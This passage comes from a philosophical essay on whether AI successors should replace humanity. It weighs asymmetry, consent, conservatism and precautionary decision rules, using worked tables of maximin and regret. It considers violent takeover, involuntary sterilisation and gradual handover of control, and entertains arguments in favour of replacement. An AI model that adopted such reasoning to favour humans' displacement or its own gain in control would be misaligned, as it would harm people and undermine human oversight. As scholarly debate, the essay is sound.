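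Even if we accept the asymmetry, it protects living people, not the continuation of humanity. Future humans do not exist yet, so they would have no complaint if we stopped having children. Some of them will almost certainly have terrible lives, and a strict believer in the asymmetry would count those lives against continuing the species while giving the happy ones no weight. This is close to Benatar's view. The asymmetry weakens the case for creating successors and the case for creating more humans in the same way.

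Bostrom and Ord point out that benefits to existing people could still be a reason to create new people, for instance if a cleverer generation would find cures for its parents' diseases. Living people may have a similar reason to create AIs that will help them, but not AIs that will kill them.

### Harm and consent

The distinction between harming and failing to benefit is easier to defend, because it does not depend on comparing existence with non-existence. Nebel describes a case where two strangers are drowning and you could save both by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Most people think you should not take it, even though more people would survive if you did. This is partly because she is your mother and partly because taking the lifebuoy would kill her, while leaving it would only let the strangers die.

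Killing people to make way for successors would be harder to justify than taking the lifebuoy, because the drowning strangers are at least in danger, while successors who do not exist are not. A critic may call this judgement omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act. Bostrom and Ord mention this bias as a possible cause of some of the experimental results, but leave aside whether there are moral limits on what we may do for a good outcome. If there are such limits, a successful calculation in favour of successors would not be enough to permit replacement.

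On this distinction, the deaths that Barnett blames on delaying AI are failures to benefit people who already exist. These failures count for more than failing to create successors, but less than killing the same people.

Consent can affect whether an act is wrong. A surgeon may expose a patient to a serious risk if the patient agrees, but not if the patient refuses, even if the operation is a good bet. Succession would put everyone at risk, and some people would certainly refuse. One participant in the online debate guessed that no plan for what comes after humanity would satisfy even half the population. Another answered that communities could choose differently, so some might upload their minds or live with AIs while others had children as before.

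Separate communities would not settle every dispute. People who object to how others treat animals, or to how a strict religious group raises its children, would still object if it happened in another community. But separate communities would let people choose for themselves whether to have human descendants, and full replacement would take that choice from everyone who wanted them. The need for consent therefore favours a future with both humans and AIs over one with AIs alone.

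### Replacing one generation with the next

Barnett objects that the people alive today will be replaced anyway. He calls them "shumanity", to distinguish them from humanity, which includes everyone who will ever live. Shumanity and its particular values will be gone in a little over a century, and nobody calls this an existential catastrophe. Barnett doubts that being replaced by AIs would be much worse than being replaced by a new generation of humans.

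Barnett's critic expected our children to share far more of our values than AIs will. The critic replied that every generation loses something when its children come to care about different things, and that it tries to limit the loss. In the critic's view, Barnett was recommending that we accept total defeat because we could not expect total victory. The critic also thought that we have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something similar to the next few, so we have no right to give their influence to AIs.

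The comparison with ordinary generations fails for a violent takeover, because children do not usually kill their parents to take their place. Barnett's comparison is stronger if humans die of old age and AIs gradually replace them. It would then matter how much those AIs had in common with us, though our distant human descendants might not resemble us closely either. One participant in another debate felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AIs that might exist instead. The critic also thought we have far fewer obligations to very distant generations.

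Barnett offered a choice between two futures to show that people care little about the survival of the species as such. In one, everyone alive lives for another century in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two years of brutal misery and a painful death, after which a completely different set of humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first, even though humanity dies out. They probably would, but mainly because they prefer a century of happiness to two years of torment. A test of whether they also care about the species would have to give the living the same fate in both futures and vary only who comes next.

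### Panickssery's preference for humans

Nina Panickssery, who writes about AI safety, openly prefers humans. Panickssery grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, and does not rely on one. Panickssery instead compares the preference to the one people have for their families. Panickssery would not kill or sterilise relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and objects to AI succession for the same reason.

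This allows enormous changes, as long as they are gradual. Panickssery would accept a process in which each generation grows out of the last and endorses the next, as humans grew out of ancestral apes. Panickssery contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Panickssery would even consider editing their own genes step by step until they became one of their own distant descendants.

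Some critics attacked the appeal to biology. One admitted to having an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose them, which they work hard to resist, and argued that we shouldn't act on a preference just because it is inborn. A defender answered that the urge to hurt people ruins other things we care about, while love of our own kind need not. The critic replied that such love does ruin them if it leaves no room in the world for other kinds of happy minds. The critic also thought humans might come to love some AIs as they love children.

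Another reader questioned the idea of endorsing every step. This reader's 2010 self would have been horrified by the person they had become by 2025. They had fought the changes for months, yet now fully approved of them. If approval can come afterwards, it is hard to say whether a series of changes passes Panickssery's test, and successors shaped to approve of their own existence would pass too easily.

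Panickssery accepts that a preference for your own family gives other people no reason to prefer your family to theirs. Similarly, a preference for humans gives no reason to someone who does not share it. But most people probably do share it, and they are entitled to resist having their descendants replaced even if they haven't proved that humans are best. The unknown-value argument is more ambitious, since it is supposed to persuade even those without this preference, such as a visitor from another planet.

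### Whether protection covers unknown goods

Suppose we had a complete list of everything valuable in human life and in the lives of possible successors. It would still be wrong to kill people without their consent. A follower of Cohen would still want to preserve humanity, and Panickssery would still prefer humans. If any of these reasons is sound, it justifies caution about succession, and Kulveit's premise that we understand value poorly would be true but unnecessary.

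The two kinds of argument might still support each other. If someone burns your locked trunk, you can complain about losing everything in it, including things you had forgotten or never knew were there, because your claim to the trunk covers its contents. Similarly, if existing humans have a claim to protection, it is natural to think that it covers all the goods in their lives, whether or not anyone has identified them. Successors who were never created have no such claim to cover the goods their lives might have contained.

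This makes a difference if the claim grows with the value of what it protects. Suppose that existing things deserve an extra weight equal to a share *k* of their value. Let *x* be the known value of a human-led future and *y* that of a successor future, and suppose that each also has the same amount of unknown value, *u*. We should then replace humanity only if

*y* − *x* > *k*(*x* + *u*).

The unknown value *u* is equal on both sides, but it does not cancel. If *x* is 10, *y* is 14 and *k* is 0.3, successors need a lead of more than 3 when *u* is 0, and their lead of 4 is enough. When *u* is 10, they need a lead of more than 6, so we should keep humans. Even if Barnett is right that our ignorance is symmetric, unknown goods would still favour the side that already exists.

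However, the argument depends on *k*. If *k* is 0, the unknowns cancel again. They also cancel if existing things get a fixed bonus, however valuable they are. Bader asks how the bonus depends on value, and I see no obvious answer. The unknown value also has to be positive on balance. If human life contains more hidden evil than hidden good, *u* is negative and successors need a smaller lead.

The right not to be killed probably does not get stronger in this way. We do not think it is worse to murder someone with a rich inner life than someone with a dull one, so learning that all humans have an unsuspected good would not make killing them a greater violation of their rights. Unknown goods can strengthen Cohen's reason to preserve humanity, but they add little to the strongest objection to a violent takeover.

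### Succession without killing

Many of these reasons depend on how humans disappear.

| Reason against succession | Everyone is killed | People are sterilised against their will | People freely stop having children |
|---|---|---|---|
| It harms people now alive | Yes | Yes, if they wanted children | Little or not at all |
| They did not consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Future humans will never live | They have no complaint | They have no complaint | They have no complaint |
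| It ends something valuable that exists | Yes | Yes | Yes, if humanity or its ways of life count |

The second row is complicated because each couple might freely decide against having children without anyone agreeing to the end of humanity. People might also have few children because AI had made it hard to earn a living, or because AI companions were designed to be more appealing than human ones. Those choices would be free only in a limited sense. But if people were well off and well informed, and chose AI successors over descendants of their own, it would be hard to say whom they had wronged.

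Cohen's conservatism is the main reason left in that case, and Pugh and colleagues identify a problem for it. The individual humans who exist would all live out their lives, and future humans do not exist to be conserved. A conservative objection would therefore have to treat humanity itself as an existing thing. Nebel's version of the principle makes this easier because it covers cultures, practices and traditions, which can be lost without anyone being killed. A language, for example, is lost when its last speaker dies, even of natural causes.

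Slow change can also be a way of preserving something. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same, and Pugh and colleagues note that it has gained new buildings, plumbing and electricity without becoming a different college. They argue that humans have similarly become less violent and better at abstract thinking without losing anything we should regret. If people gradually altered themselves until they resembled AIs, a conservative might accept the result as a later form of humanity. Separately built machines that took over as the last humans died would be harder to see that way, unless humans had raised them and passed on enough of the human way of life.

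A peaceful and voluntary succession would therefore avoid the objections about killing and consent, but it could destroy unknown human goods as completely as a massacre would. Kulveit's argument would then rest only on our ignorance of those goods and on whatever reason we have to preserve human ways of life.

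## What precautionary rules say when both sides carry unknowns

Kulveit's argument depends on the premise that we should not risk an irreversible loss while we understand so little of what is at stake. This is a precautionary rule, like those governments have adopted for pollution and genetically modified crops. Such a rule might favour keeping humans even if the unknowns on both sides were equal, because following it means guarding against the worst outcomes instead of adding up all the gains and losses.

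### The general form

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. Its supporters often cite asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible harm threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. A 1998 statement from a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

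The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version has the same three parts, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. For AI succession, the parts might be:

- **Damage condition:** replacing humanity would permanently destroy unknown goods.
- **Knowledge condition:** this is possible, for all we know.
- **Remedy:** keep humans.

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes the precautionary principle, very roughly, as advice to put avoiding catastrophe first, even when taking the risk could bring substantial benefits. A cautious person can therefore give less weight to the forgone-goods limb of the symmetry objection, which is about benefits we would miss. But the human-disvalue limb is about a harm that would continue, and precaution applies to that harm as much as to any other.

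### The charge of paralysis

Manson mainly criticizes a version of the precautionary principle that he calls the catastrophe principle, under which we should avoid anything that might lead to catastrophe. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in the Christian God. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God severely punishes people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run.

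The catastrophe principle forbids all three options for AI succession because each might lead to catastrophe. Replacing humanity now might destroy unknown goods, and ruling out successors might prolong a terrible evil for as long as humans last. While humanity waits, it might go extinct or hostile AI systems might take over.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same charge about regulation in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because both regulating and not regulating create risks, and he repeats the charge in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Hansson likewise concludes in *The Limits of Precaution* (1997) that we have to apply precaution symmetrically.

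Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. People dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and neglect the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human intervention. Both tendencies could make a human-led future look safer than it is. For example, we can picture losing human music and friendship, but we can't picture missing out on a good that nobody has ever had.

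According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein assumes, without saying so, that any risk, however small, triggers it, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Past cases such as asbestos seem to refute the second assumption. This reply is much less useful against Barnett, who claims that with succession we have no more reason to fear one side than the other. His opponents need some evidence that the risks are unequal, or a rule that works even if they are equal.

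### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's illustration of it. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the outcomes are, B is the sensible choice.

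Maximin can also be absurd. If two options differ only slightly in their worst cases, it ignores even a huge difference in their best ones. In a 2006 paper, Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of them adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can reliably say how likely the outcomes are.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
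3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Succession clearly meets the condition about probabilities, but whether people care little about further gains depends on their values. Someone content with a good human future might give up the chance of a much better successor future, but a total utilitarian would not.

Maximin faces a more serious problem if human life may contain a great evil that nobody has noticed. The rule is attractive when the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and with that possibility open, keeping humans does not guarantee an acceptable outcome.

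The requirement that a threat be a realistic possibility also excludes much of what Kulveit fears. According to Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept this requirement. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a good is realistically at risk if nobody can conceive of it. By contrast, biological theories of consciousness give a specific reason to fear that successors would feel nothing. Gardiner's rule may therefore support caution about succession, but because of this specific danger rather than the possible loss of unknown goods.

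Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice so easy that most other rules would give the same answer as maximin, so they offer little guidance in harder cases. Sunstein also sees a risk of triviality, since people should remove a possible catastrophe if they can do so by giving up almost nothing. In practice they usually have to give up a lot. Sunstein's examples include AI, where eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single decision rule can capture what precaution is.

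### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel tries to avoid paralysis by requiring consistency. A version of the precautionary principle can justify a precaution only if that version does not also recommend against it. Steel also requires efficiency, meaning that we should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

The rule "Do nothing that might make us permanently lose unknown goods" counts against replacing humanity, but it also counts against ruling successors out, since we might then lose the goods only they could have. The rule therefore cannot justify a permanent ban, or even waiting, because a wait might end in extinction or a ban that nobody lifts.

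Steel solves this by adjusting the rule. We choose a safety target, define harm as missing that target, and look for the least demanding standard of evidence that makes the rule consistent. Suppose the target is to keep the choice between humans and successors open, and the rule is "Do nothing that would probably close this choice." Replacing humanity would close it, and so would an effective permanent ban. The rule allows waiting if the choice will probably remain open. Efficiency then favours a wait that sacrifices little, perhaps one that ends unless people renew it.

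This version is consistent, but what it recommends depends heavily on the aim. Someone worried about hidden evils in human life might aim to end them as soon as possible, while someone who follows Cohen might aim to preserve whatever valuable things exist now. Consistency rules out some ways of pursuing these aims, but it does not determine which aim to have. The reason to keep the choice open has to come from elsewhere, such as the prospect of learning more.

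Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a version of the principle that Steel favours, which says that if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe, we should phase out or significantly restrict that activity. This would justify restricting succession if we count a future without experience as a catastrophe and accept a biological theory of consciousness as plausible. An appeal to unknown goods alone would not be enough, because it includes no mechanism.

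Steel also argues for precaution on historical grounds. In environmental policy, Steel argues, governments have often acted too late against serious dangers but have rarely rushed into harmful and unnecessary regulation. Boyer points out that this supports precaution about health and the environment, and asks whether a similar argument could justify applying precaution more widely. We have no record of earlier AI successions. The nearest record may be Williams's list of past moral catastrophes, which gives us as much reason to distrust human rule as to distrust new technology.

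Some defenders of precaution try to avoid paralysis by distinguishing harming from failing to benefit. Steel replies that regulation is itself an action, so a government that harms people by regulating cannot claim that it merely failed to help them. The same applies to a ban on successors, which governments would have to enforce against people who already exist.

In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson doubts that Steel's version is clear or fair enough to use. Manson says Steel leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague, and in practice treats damage as irreversible if recovery takes a long time. If successors restored humanity after 10,000 years, it is unclear whether the loss would count as irreversible. Manson also warns that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times. For example, we might demand unusually strong evidence that successors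 are conscious because a mistake would be terrible, and then apply a cautious rule to the result for the same reason.

### Possibilities that deserve weight

Since anyone can invent endless possible disasters, Hansson suggests three criteria for deciding which uncertainties to take most seriously: novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. These criteria apply both to replacing humanity and to keeping it.

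Novelty matters because we can learn little about new situations from past experience. No species has ever handed its world to minds it designed, so replacement would be unprecedented. A human-led future would also be new, though it seems familiar if we imagine it as a continuation of the past. Humans have never lived for centuries alongside machines that could replace them, or kept a worldwide ban on building such machines.

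If a danger has no limits in space or time, nobody is left outside it to recover or help. Replacing humanity could affect the whole future and everywhere its successors reached. Permanently ruling out successors also has no limit in time, and any hidden evil in human life could spread if humans settled other planets. This criterion therefore counts against both permanent options. A wait with an end date is limited in time, although the effects of what happens during it may not be.

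People who interfere with a complex system often cannot predict how its parts will respond. Nobody fully understands how languages, families and economies depend on one another, and replacing humanity would end them. But humans also interfere with complex systems, including the climate and most of the world's ecosystems. It is also doubtful that human civilisation is in balance, since it has changed enormously in the past two centuries and is still changing.

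Under these criteria, the uncertainties of replacement count for more than those of keeping humans for now. But a situation that meets the criteria could turn out much better than we expect as well as much worse. The features that make an unknown catastrophe among successors worth worrying about also make unknown goods among them worth considering. The criteria therefore support caution only if we also have a reason to care more about bad surprises than good ones.

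### Maximin and regret in one table

Besides maximin, some supporters of precaution propose minimax regret. An option's regret is the difference between what it gives us and the best we could have had in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Hansson uses a dying lake to show that maximin and minimax regret can disagree. Adding iron acetate to the water might save the lake but would harm land animals. Hansson assigns −5 to that harm and −12 to the death of the lake. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover by itself, survive only if treated, or die regardless. The worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treatment.

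We can compare the options for AI succession in the same way. Suppose a good human-led future is worth 10, a good successor future 30, and a bad future of either kind −10. Waiting reduces the value by 2, and if we learn which futures are good, we choose the better one.

| Option | Both good | Only humans good | Only successors good | Both bad | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
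| Replace now | 30 | −10 | 30 | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| Never | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 40 |
| Wait and learn | 28 | 8 | 28 | −12 | −12 | 2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then replace | 28 | −12 | 28 | −12 | −12 | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then keep humans | 8 | 8 | −12 | −12 | −12 | 42 |

Maximin ranks replacing humanity now and never replacing it equally, and ranks waiting below both because its worst case is slightly worse. Minimax regret strongly favours waiting if we will learn the answer, but favours replacing humanity now if we will learn nothing.

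### What the results rest on

Maximin's verdict against waiting depends entirely on the case in which both futures are bad. There, the table assumes that knowing the truth does not help, so the 2 we spent on waiting is wasted. But people who discovered a great evil in human life might be able to reduce it. If they could raise a bad human-led future from −10 to −5, the worst case of waiting would be −7, and maximin would prefer waiting to replacing humanity now. (People who had ruled out successors could do the same research and make the same reforms, so maximin would still not separate "wait" from "never".)

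The tie between replacing now and never replacing also depends on the worst human future being as bad as the worst successor future. If the worst successor future were worth −1,000, perhaps because software could suffer on a vast scale, maximin would favour never replacing humanity, with waiting a close second. If the worst human future were worse than the worst successor future, maximin would favour replacement. The rule therefore requires us to compare worst cases that we may be unable to describe. Hansson also concludes that precaution is possible only when we can compare outcomes well enough to tell which is worst.

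Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is and what we would give up to avoid it. The difference between −10 and −12 is small, so it would be odd to let it alone decide the choice. When worst cases are close, Sunstein thinks a much better best case may justify taking the option with the slightly worse one. By this reasoning, waiting beats never replacing humanity, because its best case is 28 instead of 10. But replacing humanity now has a best case of 30, and its worst case is also better than that of waiting.

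*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* describes a compromise called the Hurwicz criterion, which has the same result. It gives the best case a weight of β and the worst case a weight of 1 − β. Replacing now then scores 40β − 10, never replacing scores 20β − 10, and waiting scores 40β − 12. Replacing now scores highest unless β is 0, when it ties with never replacing. Waiting loses because the rule uses only each option's best and worst cases, which leaves out how waiting would help if humans were good and successors were bad, the case critics of succession fear most.

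Minimax regret counts this case, but it also counts forgone goods in full, so it doesn't inherently favor humanity. Never replacing humanity has the largest regret of the three main options, because humans might be bad and successors good. Waiting does well because learning lets us avoid both wrongly replacing humanity and wrongly keeping it. If waiting gave us full knowledge, it would still have the smallest regret as long as the loss from waiting was below 20.

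The rule's weakness is that it ignores probabilities. Even if there is a 99% chance that we will learn the answer by waiting, the remaining 1% leaves waiting with a maximum regret of at least 22, so minimax regret favours replacing humanity now. Expected value is less sensitive to such small chances. If the four cases are equally likely, replacing humanity now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8 + 5*L*, where *L* is the chance of learning, so waiting is better if *L* is above 40%. But this calculation requires probabilities, which these rules were meant to avoid.

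The philosopher Martin Peterson has discussed another rule, which removes any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed level. If the level is −5, the rule leads to paralysis because it removes every option in the table. If the level is −11, it removes only waiting, which most people would consider the most cautious choice.

### A milder form of pessimism

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for emphasising bad outcomes. One is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight. The other is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when we cannot give precise ones. Ambiguity aversion may support caution better than maximin does, because it can use what we know about humans.

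Suppose we put the chance that a human-led future is good somewhere between 60% and 95%, and the chance that a successor future is good between 10% and 90%. With the values in the table, the midpoints of these ranges give a human-led future an expected value of 5.5 and a successor future 10. If we take the lowest chances instead, the values are

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

for humans and

0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × (−10) = −6

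for successors. An ambiguity-averse person would therefore keep humans, even though the midpoints favour successors.

Knowing more about humans helps here because it rules out the most pessimistic estimates. But if we thought the chance of a good human-led future could be below 20%, that future's lowest expected value would fall below −6, and the same pessimism would favour succession. Someone who believes in hidden human evils can therefore use ambiguity aversion too, but only if they are much more doubtful about human life than most people are. Someone who rejects this pessimism can also reasonably ask why they should plan for unfavourable probabilities rather than average ones.

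### Options between humans and successors

Under the Wingspread statement, people should also examine "the full range of alternatives". The comparison so far has been between a world of humans and a world of successors, but humans and AIs might instead live together as moral peers, as Barnett hopes, or divide resources between separate communities, as Shulman and Bostrom propose. Turner and Hartzell likewise note that a precaution can reduce the likelihood or size of a harm without banning the activity.

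The results depend on whether successors and humans compete for resources. For the competitive case, suppose successors get two thirds of a fixed stock and humans get one third, and each population produces value or disvalue in proportion to its share. Without competition, suppose each can flourish or fail as fully as it would alone.

| Arrangement | Both good | Only humans good | Only successors good | Both bad | Worst case | Largest regret |
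|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the resources | 23.3 | −3.3 | 16.7 | −10 | −10 | 13.3 |
| Coexist without competing | 40 | 0 | 20 | −20 | −20 | 10 |

If nobody can learn which futures are good, dividing resources between humans and successors has a smaller maximum regret than replacing humanity now or never replacing it, and so does coexistence without competition. Dividing resources is like spreading savings across several investments, and its worst case is no worse than that of either extreme. Coexistence without competition offers the greatest gain but also has the worst possible outcome, because humans and successors could both turn out badly. Maximin would therefore reject it.

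Sharing the world between humans and AI successors would largely answer the part of the objection about forgone goods, because nobody would have to give up all human goods to get some successor goods. It would do much less to answer the part about human disvalue, since any hidden evil in human life could continue, and it would add the risk of hidden evils among successors.

Some goods might also be impossible to share. People may value finding things out partly because nobody else can do it for them, and they could lose that value if they lived beside minds that already knew the answers. Successors might have goods that depend on running their own civilisation. In both cases, the beings would survive coexistence but lose what was valuable about their way of life.

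Coexistence is also hard to reverse, since people could not simply delete successors who were moral patients. Starting with a few would limit the damage if their lives went badly, and at that stage coexistence would be a form of waiting.

Even if AI started with little control, a series of cautious decisions could still lead to it replacing humans. Each time an AI proved safer than a human at driving, surgery or running a power grid, handing over the task might be the cautious choice. Hansson warns that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness". To preserve coexistence, people would need to limit the total control they gave away, even if each transfer seemed safe.
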